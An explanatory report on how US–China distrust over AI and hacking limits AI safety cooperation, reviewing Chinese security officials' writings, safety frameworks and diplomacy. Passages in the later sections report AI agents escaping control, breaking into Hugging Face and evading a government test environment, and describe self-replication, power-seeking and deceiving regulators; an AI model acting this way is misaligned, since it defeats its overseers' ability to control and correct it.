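# US–China distrust over AI and hacking, and how it limits cooperation on AI safety

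## Background: the two governments, the terms and the problem of trust

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and officials in both countries say the technology could do serious harm across borders. Yet the two governments find it hard to work together against the risk of AI escaping human control, even though it could endanger both countries.

Ignorance of the danger is probably not the main reason the two governments cooperate so little on AI safety. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that misuse of AI, or loss of control over it, could do catastrophic harm. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 American and Chinese documents in the original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents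 date from April 2024 or earlier, many come from companies, and an author can list a risk without ranking it high. Still, they make it hard to argue that either side thinks AI is harmless.

The greater difficulty lies in what governments must do to cooperate on AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI systems through accident, misuse or loss of human control. A government that slows its own AI work or admits to an accident gives its rival an opening and has to hope the rival will not exploit it. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that if officials see every AI advance as one side's gain and the other's loss, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when they most need it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said in November 2026 that the two countries had to work together to reduce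 AI's risks, though they would go on competing over the technology (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Two grievances add to the distrust. Chinese security officials describe AI mainly as an area of rivalry in which the United States is the threat. American officials say China broke a 2015 promise not to steal business secrets by hacking. Each government disputes the other's account, so both claims need to be checked against the evidence.

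### Who speaks and acts for each government

In China the Communist Party directs the state. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, also chairs the Central Commission for National Security. The Party created the commission to centralise security work under its own leadership, as the Chinese government explains in its white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025).

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and secret police agency. Greitens (2025) describes its tasks as counterintelligence, state security and surveillance at home and abroad, and sees signs that its political influence has grown under Xi. Its minister, Chen Yixin, writes about AI under his own name. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called his article of 13 September 2026 one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about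 the technology. Because the ministry's job is to look for foreign threats, it will tend to write about them. Chen's articles are therefore better evidence of how the security services see AI than of what the whole leadership thinks.

The MSS also figures in American complaints about hacking. In *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, Segal cites unnamed officials who told the Washington Post that much Chinese hacking had moved from the military to the MSS after American prosecutors charged five military hackers in May 2014. Some of the Americans who read Chen's warnings about foreign AI therefore regard his ministry as partly responsible for the hacking.

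The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, oversees the country's AI safety frameworks and manages the magazine that published Chen's article. Wang Lihong, of its cybersecurity bureau, described five kinds of AI risk at a press conference on 1 September 2026, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The Foreign Ministry responds to foreign statements. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun answered American warnings about AI that month by calling for "open, inclusive" development, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an adversary.

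The White House sets the American position. President Donald Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and the official names of the current talks follow his usage. The Treasury conducts the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng negotiated the outline of the talks in New York in September 2026, in meetings that also dealt with trade and investment, as The Business Times reported in *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. The officials who handle AI safety for the two leaders therefore deal with each other mainly on tariffs.

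Trump and Bessent draw different lessons from the American lead in AI. In May 2026, Bessent said the United States could hold AI talks with China because it was ahead, and doubted the talks would be the same if China were ahead (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In September, Trump said a country in the lead does not open its technology to the other side (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

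The Commerce Department administers export controls, the limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making tools abroad. It tightened them on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But Commerce is not always more hawkish than the Treasury. Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was slow to restrict certain chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

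The American intelligence agencies spy on China, watch for Chinese spying and help identify hackers. The Business Times reported that security agencies have also joined American AI companies in accusing Chinese firms of systematically copying American models, a charge Beijing rejects as groundless. Those companies, rather than the ministries, build most frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

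### Anquan and holistic national security

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies, so a translator from Chinese has to choose between them, usually from context. In its bilingual text of *China's National Security in the New Era*, the Chinese government translates *anquan* both ways in one sentence, in "the safety of the people" and "political security".

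In writing about AI, the context often doesn't show whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". In the title of his September 2026 article, which Lianhe Zaobao gives in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, Chen calls for a barrier of "AI *anquan*". Translating this as "AI safety" suggests an article about systems that malfunction, but Chen begins with hostile forces spreading political rumours. Always using "AI security", however, would obscure the places where Chinese officials do worry about systems that fail. When the meaning is unclear, it is better to keep the Chinese word.

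American vocabulary also shifts. Siddiqui and colleagues observed that the second Trump administration avoided the word "safety" in its early statements on AI but kept much of the earlier policy towards China.

The broad meaning of *anquan* fits holistic national security, the doctrine that governs the word's official use. Xi proposed the doctrine in April 2014, at the first full meeting of the commission he chairs. Under it, Chinese officials treat politics, ideology, the economy and technology, as well as defence, as matters of national security. The government now lists twenty such fields, including food, the deep sea, data and AI.

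The white paper does not rank these fields equally. It describes the people's safety as the purpose of national security and political security as its foundation, and political security means above all keeping the Communist Party in power. Officials must also stop non-political risks from becoming political ones. An official who applies this to AI has reason to worry about a faked video that discredits the Party at least as much as about a model that does not follow its instructions. This is an inference from the doctrine's order of priorities, and Chinese texts on AI are a better test of it.

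The white paper also accuses "anti-China forces in the West" of trying to encircle and undermine China. The Chinese version admits that others still control some of the core technologies China needs, but the official English version omits this. Ten years after Xi's speech, Chen concluded in *全面贯彻总体国家安全观*, an essay for the Party journal *Qiushi*, that China needed more technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions.

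The same doctrine also allows for cooperation, because it includes "international common security", the idea that states should consider one another's security while protecting their own. A Chinese negotiator could cite the doctrine either to support a joint safety measure or to refuse one. Leaders in both China and the United States regard a lead in advanced AI as vital to national security.

### Loss of control, espionage and attribution

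Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a program might copy itself onto computers its operators cannot find and keep running after they order it to stop.

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. The latter could happen if AI systems far more capable than people came to run society and nobody could take the power back. Loss of control can also be less severe, as when a program runs out of control in one company's network for a week without threatening anyone's survival.

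Scientists from both countries have discussed these dangers in Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts outside government who may inform officials. Siddiqui and colleagues report that participants in one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, said AI systems would cross "red lines" if they copied themselves without permission or deceived regulators.

Commercial cyber espionage is hacking by or for a state to give its companies a competitive advantage, as when state hackers copy an aircraft maker's designs and pass them to a domestic competitor. Political espionage is spying for government or military purposes. The usual example is the theft of data on 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the American government's personnel agency.

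American officials blamed that theft on hackers in China but treated it as something states do to each other. Segal recalls that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, expressed some professional admiration for it. The 2015 pledge covered only commercial theft, so a Chinese intrusion can be large and damaging without breaking the pledge.

Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyber operation and on whose behalf. To blame the Chinese state for a break-in at an American company, for instance, investigators must trace the intruders and then show that they worked for an arm of the state rather than for themselves. Accused governments rarely admit responsibility. In 2015, Beijing called American hacking accusations "irresponsible and unscientific".

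AI adds another difficulty because there may be no human intruder to find. Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an AI agent breaks into an electricity company in another country, the victim may see much the same traces whether the break-in was a laboratory test gone wrong or was ordered by a criminal or a government.

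### Three things called "trust"

Officials who complain of a lack of trust may mean that they do not believe the other side's stated intentions. China's Foreign Ministry has dismissed calls from American technology leaders to pace AI development for safety as "fear-mongering". Trump attributed pressure to slow AI to a wish to "stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", in remarks that CBS News quoted after the September summit. People who already suspect a rival's motives can see a proposal for caution as another reason for suspicion.

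Whether a government will keep a promise is a separate question from why it made the promise. At the end of 2015, Segal asked whether China's pledge on hacking was a real breakthrough or a manoeuvre to avert American sanctions before an important visit by Xi. A government that signs only to escape sanctions may still keep its word while the threat lasts, and a leader who signs sincerely may fail to restrain his own agencies.

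Verification means checking, by agreed methods, whether a party is keeping a commitment. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that neither government put this in a written statement. Even someone who believed both leaders completely would have no text to compare their conduct with, and no agreed way to inspect either military's command systems.

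Cooperation does not need all three equally. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, though neither considered the other friendly. Good verification can make up for much doubt about motives. A hotline for warning of AI incidents, like the one the two governments agreed to in September 2026, requires less verification than a limit on AI development would. But the official who takes the call must still decide whether to believe a rival's claim that an intrusion was accidental.

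### Timeline

- **15 April 2014:** Xi Jinping proposes the doctrine of holistic national security.
- **25 September 2015:** Barack Obama and Xi announce a pledge against commercial cyber espionage.
- **November 2023:** Both governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks.
- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva, which 24 Chasa covered in *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*.
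- **November 2024:** Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- **14 May 2026:** During a Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, Bessent announces that the two countries will begin talks on AI.
- **13 September 2026:** Chen Yixin publishes his article on AI risks in the CAC's magazine.
- **24 September 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Washington, where the two governments establish the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and agree to create an incident channel, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
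- **16 November 2026:** The Commerce Department tightens export controls on AI chips bound for data centres in third countries.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, which The Straits Times described in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

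## Which AI dangers Chinese security officials put first

Much of the evidence that Chinese security officials see AI as a field of rivalry comes from an article by State Security Minister Chen Yixin in the magazine *China Cyberspace*, dated 13 September 2026.

Chen starts with what China stands to gain. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening, where Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and begins listing eight points of guidance from Xi. According to these, China must treat AI as a strategic industry, make innovation the main driving force and security the baseline, and consider the well-being of all humanity. Chen then describes six risks and proposes remedies.

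### The six risks

Chen's account of the risks, reprinted by the finance website JRJ as *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), begins with political and ideological security. By June 2026, he writes, AI products had more than 500 million users in China. He says "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives can use faked recordings, machine-written posts and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen calls this "cognitive warfare", an attempt to change what people in China believe, and says it directly threatens the country's political system and official ideology.

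The danger here comes from people who use AI as a tool. Chen does not say who these "hostile forces" are, and the phrase could cover foreign governments, exiles and critics at home. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of a faked video that shows Xi making an announcement he never made and spreads before anyone can correct it.

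On **cyberattack**, Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI has made it much faster to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. In the same sentence he says that "some countries and organisations" can now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and complete complex hacking tasks automatically, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Chen does not allege that the United States has used either model against China, though a reader could easily infer it. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, also points out that Chen makes no such allegation.

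In Chen's argument, the threat comes partly from foreign states and partly from the low cost of attacks. Martin mentions a case that fits the second point rather awkwardly. Days before the article appeared, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for unknown flaws and had found several in a major security product. It identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The case supports Chen's concern about cheap hacking with American models, but it also shows that the hackers need not be American. Chen did not discuss China's own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

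Chen blames **espionage and data leaks** on three things. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather and sort state data, trade secrets and personal information. Careless Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign AI products. Some open-source agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer, have design faults. Chen mentions "Lobster", a tool that became a craze in China in early 2026, and says outsiders could take over the devices it runs on. The complaint about trade secrets resembles one that American officials have made about China for more than a decade.

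The threat under **technological monopoly** is foreign governments. Chen accuses "relevant countries" of using their lead in theory, models and computing power to hold others back, through blacklists of companies, technology controls, control of industry standards and closed-source software. He writes that they do this in the name of national security. Lianhe Zaobao reads the passage as criticism of the United States without naming it, and Bloomberg likened it to a July speech in which Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security. The harm Chen describes is that China would have too little AI, which makes this item different in kind from a warning about what AI might do.

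Under **social governance**, Chen discusses problems with AI itself and mentions no foreign enemy. He worries about algorithms whose reasoning nobody can inspect, corrupted training data that magnifies existing prejudice, and automated decisions for which no one is clearly responsible. He adds that laws and ethical rules keep falling behind the technology. Western AI safety researchers would recognise most of these concerns, though the harms Chen has in mind are bias, public distrust and unclear liability.

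Chen's last subject is **warfare**. He writes that whoever can use algorithms to see in more detail, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as proof that AI has moved from a supporting role to a key one. The threat he describes is an opponent with better military AI. He does not mention that a military system could malfunction and start a fight neither side wanted.

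Foreign states or unnamed enemies account for most of the danger in five of the six items. The item on social governance is mainly about AI's own defects, which are also a smaller part of the item on data leaks.

### Existential risk and the remedies

An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*, noted that Chen did not mention existential risks or slowing AI down, and neither appears in the text of his six risks. His remarks about automated decisions and "Lobster" come closest. But in the "Lobster" case an outsider seizes control of the program, which is a familiar kind of security flaw rather than a loss of human control.

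The omission is striking because Chinese and foreign scientists had been discussing the danger in public for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also warned the day before of the "reckless" speed of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. But Chen's silence about Amodei's warning is weak evidence of anything, since a long article in an official magazine can hardly have been written overnight in reply, and Bloomberg found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

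Chen's first remedy is the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and of data, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports in *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026). He then asks for closer coordination between agencies, a monitoring platform that can give early warning of AI risks, more technological innovation, better laws and new forms of public education. Deeper international cooperation comes last. On innovation, he is asking China to move faster in the areas where it depends on other countries. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he wants more research on chips, software frameworks and the basic principles of AI, as well as shared pools of data.

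Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told Infobae that Beijing was using the article to draw a red line before the Washington talks. He thought Beijing was treating AI safety as a matter of rivalry and telling foreigners that it would never give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

Gao may be right about the red line, but the article is weaker evidence of a negotiating position than it appears. Chen had written about cyber threats for the same magazine in 2023 and September 2025, and China's National Cybersecurity Week opened the day after the 2026 article came out, so an article by the minister on digital threats could be expected that week even without a summit. The two governments still agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel eleven days after it was published. That agreement does not refute Gao, because a channel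 for warnings does not require China to give up its data sovereignty or political security. A proposal to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be a better test of Gao's claim.

### The ministry's earlier warnings

Chen's list mostly matches earlier warnings from his ministry, which suggests that it reflects more than the mood of September 2026. Liu reports in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* that Chen wrote in 2023 about cyberattacks, data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven cognitive warfare, and called internet rumours the most prevalent hazard.

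On 16 November 2023, about two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Ministry of State Security published a notice on AI and national security. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists data theft, cyberattack, economic security and military security among the notice's subjects. Cai, reporting for the South China Morning Post, quotes the ministry as saying that AI "may fundamentally change the existing national security landscape in the near future". The ministry therefore took AI very seriously, but it was worried about other dangers than losing control of AI, which was a subject of the declaration.

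The 2025 notices were aimed at the general public. In July the ministry warned that malicious actors could use AI as a "hidden weapon" to fabricate disinformation, steal data and stir up ideological confrontation (Global Times, *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused*, 2025).

A notice issued that August fits the pattern less well. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that it concerned training data contaminated with false information, invented stories and biased viewpoints. A model trained on bad data can fail even if no one has tampered with it, so the warning is about reliability as well as hostile acts. Zou's report for China Daily also illustrates the ambiguity of *anquan*, since it uses both "AI safety" and "security risks" for the ministry's concern. "Biased viewpoints" may well include political views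 that the Party dislikes, so even here the ministry's interest in sound engineering is hard to separate from its interest in controlling information.

Chen came closest to an explicit ranking in September 2025. Jiang (2025) reports in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* that he said the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity was the efforts of certain countries to suppress China's cyber technology industry and block its cooperation with others. This is stronger evidence than the order of a list, but it is narrower, because Chen was ranking external risks to cybersecurity rather than all the dangers of AI.

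In April 2026 Chen wrote about threats to China in general for the Party journal *Qiushi*. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists six: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by a hegemonic power, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. AI falls under the last of these. In the translated essay, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), Chen describes that contest as having reached the stage of "close-quarters combat". His list of what AI did in the conflict with Iran reappears almost word for word in the September article. Some of what looks new in the September article was therefore stock language by then, so it is better evidence of the ministry's settled view than of any change in it.

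### Whether falling behind is the greater danger

In the *Qiushi* essay, Chen also connects AI development with security, reasoning that neither development nor security can last without the other. He attributes to Xi the view that the two are like a pair of wings or a pair of wheels.

The first half of that formula could easily be extended to argue that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity of all. The argument would be roughly that a country that depends on foreign chips and models can be cut off from them, and that its rivals will have better weapons and find the flaws in its networks before it does. A slowdown makes these problems worse for whichever country is behind, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster with advanced AI is shared by everyone and may seem remote. An official who accepts these premises will think that slowing down would leave the country vulnerable.

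Chen's own formula is more balanced than this. If officials came to believe that advanced AI was about to escape control, they could defend a pause by quoting its second half, that development without security cannot last. Whether they would favor restraint depends on how likely they think each danger is, which can't be inferred from the slogan.

The state's actions favour development. In its 2025 "AI Plus" plan, which Cowhig summarises, the State Council, China's cabinet, wants to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare and government, and to promote it in cooperation abroad. The section on government includes policing and disaster response. Chen's ministry is warning about a technology that the rest of the state has been ordered to adopt, which may explain why its warnings are mostly about hostile or careless users rather than the technology itself.

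The order of topics in the government's May 2025 white paper reflects its rule that political security comes first. The chapter on what national security must support has five parts, starting with the Party's hold on power and the socialist system and ending with keeping "emerging fields" safe and reliable, where AI fits best. That part may come last mainly because its subject is the newest.

Xi's doctrine puts political security first, so any senior official listing security risks under it would do the same, however likely he thought a damaging fake video was. Chen's article doesn't grade its six risks by likelihood or severity. Each heading has its own adverb (AI affects politics "systematically", upgrades cyberattack "disruptively", and changes warfare "fundamentally"), but these look more like parallel rhetoric than a scale. The contents of the list are therefore better evidence of Chen's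 concerns than its order. The list omits loss of control, which is harder to explain as a convention of official writing.

### Voices outside the ministry

Chinese specialists who meet foreign counterparts stress other dangers. In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a report on the misuse of AI by terrorists and international criminal groups. It grew out of meetings in Munich that February with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. One chapter is about whether China and the United States can contain the danger together.

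A terrorist with a capable model threatens both countries, so terrorist use of AI is a suitable subject for cooperation, unlike "hostile forces". But the CISS scholars, like Chen, had their own reasons for their choice. Their work is dialogue with Americans, so they look for topics that Americans will discuss.

Surveys of the Chinese public or of students are less direct evidence of officials' views. Two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024. The students ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. In a separate question, about 17 per cent agreed that AI could threaten human existence and 64 per cent disagreed.

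Many of these students still saw dangers in AI and value in cooperation. Existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes when they were asked which AI risks worried them most. About 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, and about 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Thirty-five per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43 per cent opposed it.

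AI also came last when the research group Rethink Priorities put a nearly identical question to American adults, so the low ranking is not distinctively Chinese. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, however, 17 per cent called extinction caused by AI very likely and another 27 per cent somewhat likely, well above the share of Chinese students who agreed that AI could threaten humanity. But the questions offered different choices, and a sample of elite students is not comparable with a sample of all adults.

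The survey is weak evidence about officials' views. The students answered through university-only online forums for a small payment, and respondents may not be typical even of their classmates. Some will become officials, but few can have been officials in 2026, and models have changed enormously since April 2024. Students and officials can also have very different concerns. The students' greatest worry about AI was surveillance. Chen, whose ministry carries out surveillance, mentions the misuse of personal information by companies and foreign spies, but his six risks do not include its use by the state.

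### Comparison with American intelligence

Infobae contrasts Chen's article with an American debate about machines that escape human control. The contrast is real, but the people being compared have different jobs. Amodei and Altman run companies that build frontier models and know first-hand what their systems do in tests, while Chen runs an intelligence service, so the fair comparison is with American intelligence officials.

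Western intelligence agencies describe the dangers of AI much as Chen does. Martin reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months rather than years. Chen makes nearly the same point about cyberattacks. In its annual threat assessment of March 2025, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It also expected the Chinese military to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks. Much of this assessment would fit in Chen's article if the two countries' names were swapped.

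The resemblance is unsurprising, since these agencies' job is to look for foreign threats. In China, loss of control belongs more naturally to the CAC, which named it as a core risk in a framework released the day after Chen's article. Even Party media have taken it up. In July 2026, Zhong Yan's commentary on the *Qiushi* website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, described a growing body of opinion that the risk is real.

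Chen's writings show that the leadership of the MSS has viewed AI in terms of rivalry with foreign powers since at least 2023. They are not evidence that Chen thinks loss of control is impossible. The MSS has a say in what China can disclose to foreigners, so its suspicion may carry weight in a negotiation even if other agencies do not share it.

For Chinese officials, political security includes protecting the Communist Party's permanent hold on power. American agencies also worry about foreign propaganda and faked recordings, especially around elections, but their job does not include keeping one party in power. American officials and Chen's ministry could at least discuss automated hacking as a shared danger. They would disagree about what counts as harm from political rumours, since Chen may see cognitive warfare in a post that an American official regards as free speech.

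## What Chinese official texts say about losing control of AI

Chen Yixin did not mention losing control of AI in his September 2026 article, but other Chinese officials had been writing about it for two years by then. They often raised it in the same documents where they complained about foreign restrictions on technology.

### The safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025

On 9 September 2024 TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published a catalogue of AI risks under the CAC's guidance. The official English version, *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), has 26 entries. In the last, the drafters warn that AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) words this more cautiously, reporting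 only that the drafters cannot rule it out.

The entry's last place is weak evidence that it was a low priority, because the document's categories are inconsistent. The document puts the entry under the ethical risks of using AI, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work, childbearing and education. It puts foreign export restrictions, with which it says "certain countries" may disrupt the supply of chips and software, under AI's inherent risks, alongside opaque algorithms and poisoned data. It therefore treats a foreign trade rule as inherent to AI, and AI's own pursuit of power as a matter of how people use it. The list does show that export restrictions and AI's pursuit of power were both official concerns in 2024.

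The usual Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), covers many kinds of failure, so counting how often officials use it would not help much either. Elsewhere in its English text, TC260 uses "loss of control" for failures in systems such as self-driving cars and medical systems that someone has misused or attacked. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It describes two senses: a machine stops working as its rules or users require, or people lose the ability to manage it. The term could therefore apply to a delivery robot that drives into a canal or to a model that spreads across the internet.

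TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released a second version in September 2025. According to The Straits Times, it now includes a scenario in which AI's intelligence makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap, after which the AI acquires resources, replicates and seeks power. The drafters also added a governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the proposed safeguards, which include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

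Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that the new principle brought existential risks into policy considerations. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

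Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, believe the drafters were writing mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. The CAC launched the document at its annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly the following week would have suited a diplomatic gesture better. The first version had also led quickly to Chinese technical standards. A domestic audience makes it more likely that the framework reflects what Chinese specialists think. But it is not binding, and it covers nearly thirty risks without showing which matter most to the Party. Until then, control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules, and Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk.

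In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies followed with more specific, practical guidelines on AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The Straits Times reports that the agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning and software flaws. The term presumably also covers ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

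### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "is always under human control". He also said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (防范失控 in Xinhua's Chinese text).

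Immediately after the sentence on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. In the Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Ng and Chan (2026) treated this as a rebuke to the United States for its curbs on sharing technology. The highest-ranking Chinese statement on human control of AI is therefore in the same paragraph as a complaint about American policy. Both come under the second of Xi's four points, after openness and innovation.

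The official English translation also loses Xi's point about balance. In Xinhua's Chinese text, he says China gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重), but in the English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI. In January, Xi had warned about future technologies in general at a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Arcesati was unsure that Chinese leaders were worried about misaligned AI. Chinese AI policy has long used the word "controllable", which can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

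Arcesati saw Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) as one sign that he might have flawed models in mind. The distinction is weaker evidence than it seems, because TC260 had already counted export restrictions among AI's inherent risks.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a modest but real shift in how Chinese leaders talk about AI safety. They used to put it at the bottom of their remarks, Lu told DigiChina, because they thought extreme dangers were remote while Chinese models lagged. Now that those models were approaching the frontier, Lu said, Beijing had more reason to address the dangers and more to gain from looking responsible to foreign customers. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

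### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide. It covers the challenges, then the failings of existing institutions, then remedies.

Qing Yuan first discusses how fast AI is changing, then the risks that cross borders. The examples from 2026 include faked recordings of politicians, and criminals who used AI to attack the water and power systems of several cities. Qing Yuan also worries that a military algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict, a danger Chen had not mentioned.

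Even more alarming, Qing Yuan writes, frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraint (已有脱离人类约束的迹象). During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), the author continues, AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major *anquan* risks that threaten human survival may even appear. The author presents only the signs of escape as already existing.

In Western writing, an intelligence explosion is a rapid chain of improvements in which AI builds better AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. But the passage also mentions unexpected goals and human survival, which makes it hard to read as being only about faster progress.

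Qing Yuan does not say what the signs of escape are or whose models have shown them. The Straits Times had reported possible examples involving both American and Chinese models. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. So the passage is not clearly an accusation against American companies. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can handle such risks alone.

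In the middle part, Qing Yuan explains why governments are failing to handle them together. Negotiations take years, forums overlap, and countries agree on principles that they then interpret differently. Finally, Qing Yuan blames geopolitics, saying that "individual countries" (个别国家) have treated AI too broadly as a security matter, repeatedly imposed unilateral export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan says this keeps reducing trust between the major powers and makes it hard to advance cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The article names no country, but the United States is the obvious candidate.

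Qing Yuan's remedies include, almost word for word, Xi's sentences on human control and on overstretching national security. Qing Yuan also wants safety red lines, without specifying them, and room for industry to experiment, but does not call for slowing AI development. Qing Yuan says full agreement is out of reach for now, so governments should build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services.

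The opening of Qing Yuan's essay shows Chinese concern about extreme risk and the middle shows rivalry with the United States, and either can be quoted without misrepresenting the text. The essay treats AI as the danger and American policy as an obstacle to dealing with it, so Qing Yuan never has to decide which is worse. But it does assign responsibility, and an official who accepted all of it could take the threat to human survival seriously and still think that Washington should make the next move by lifting its controls.

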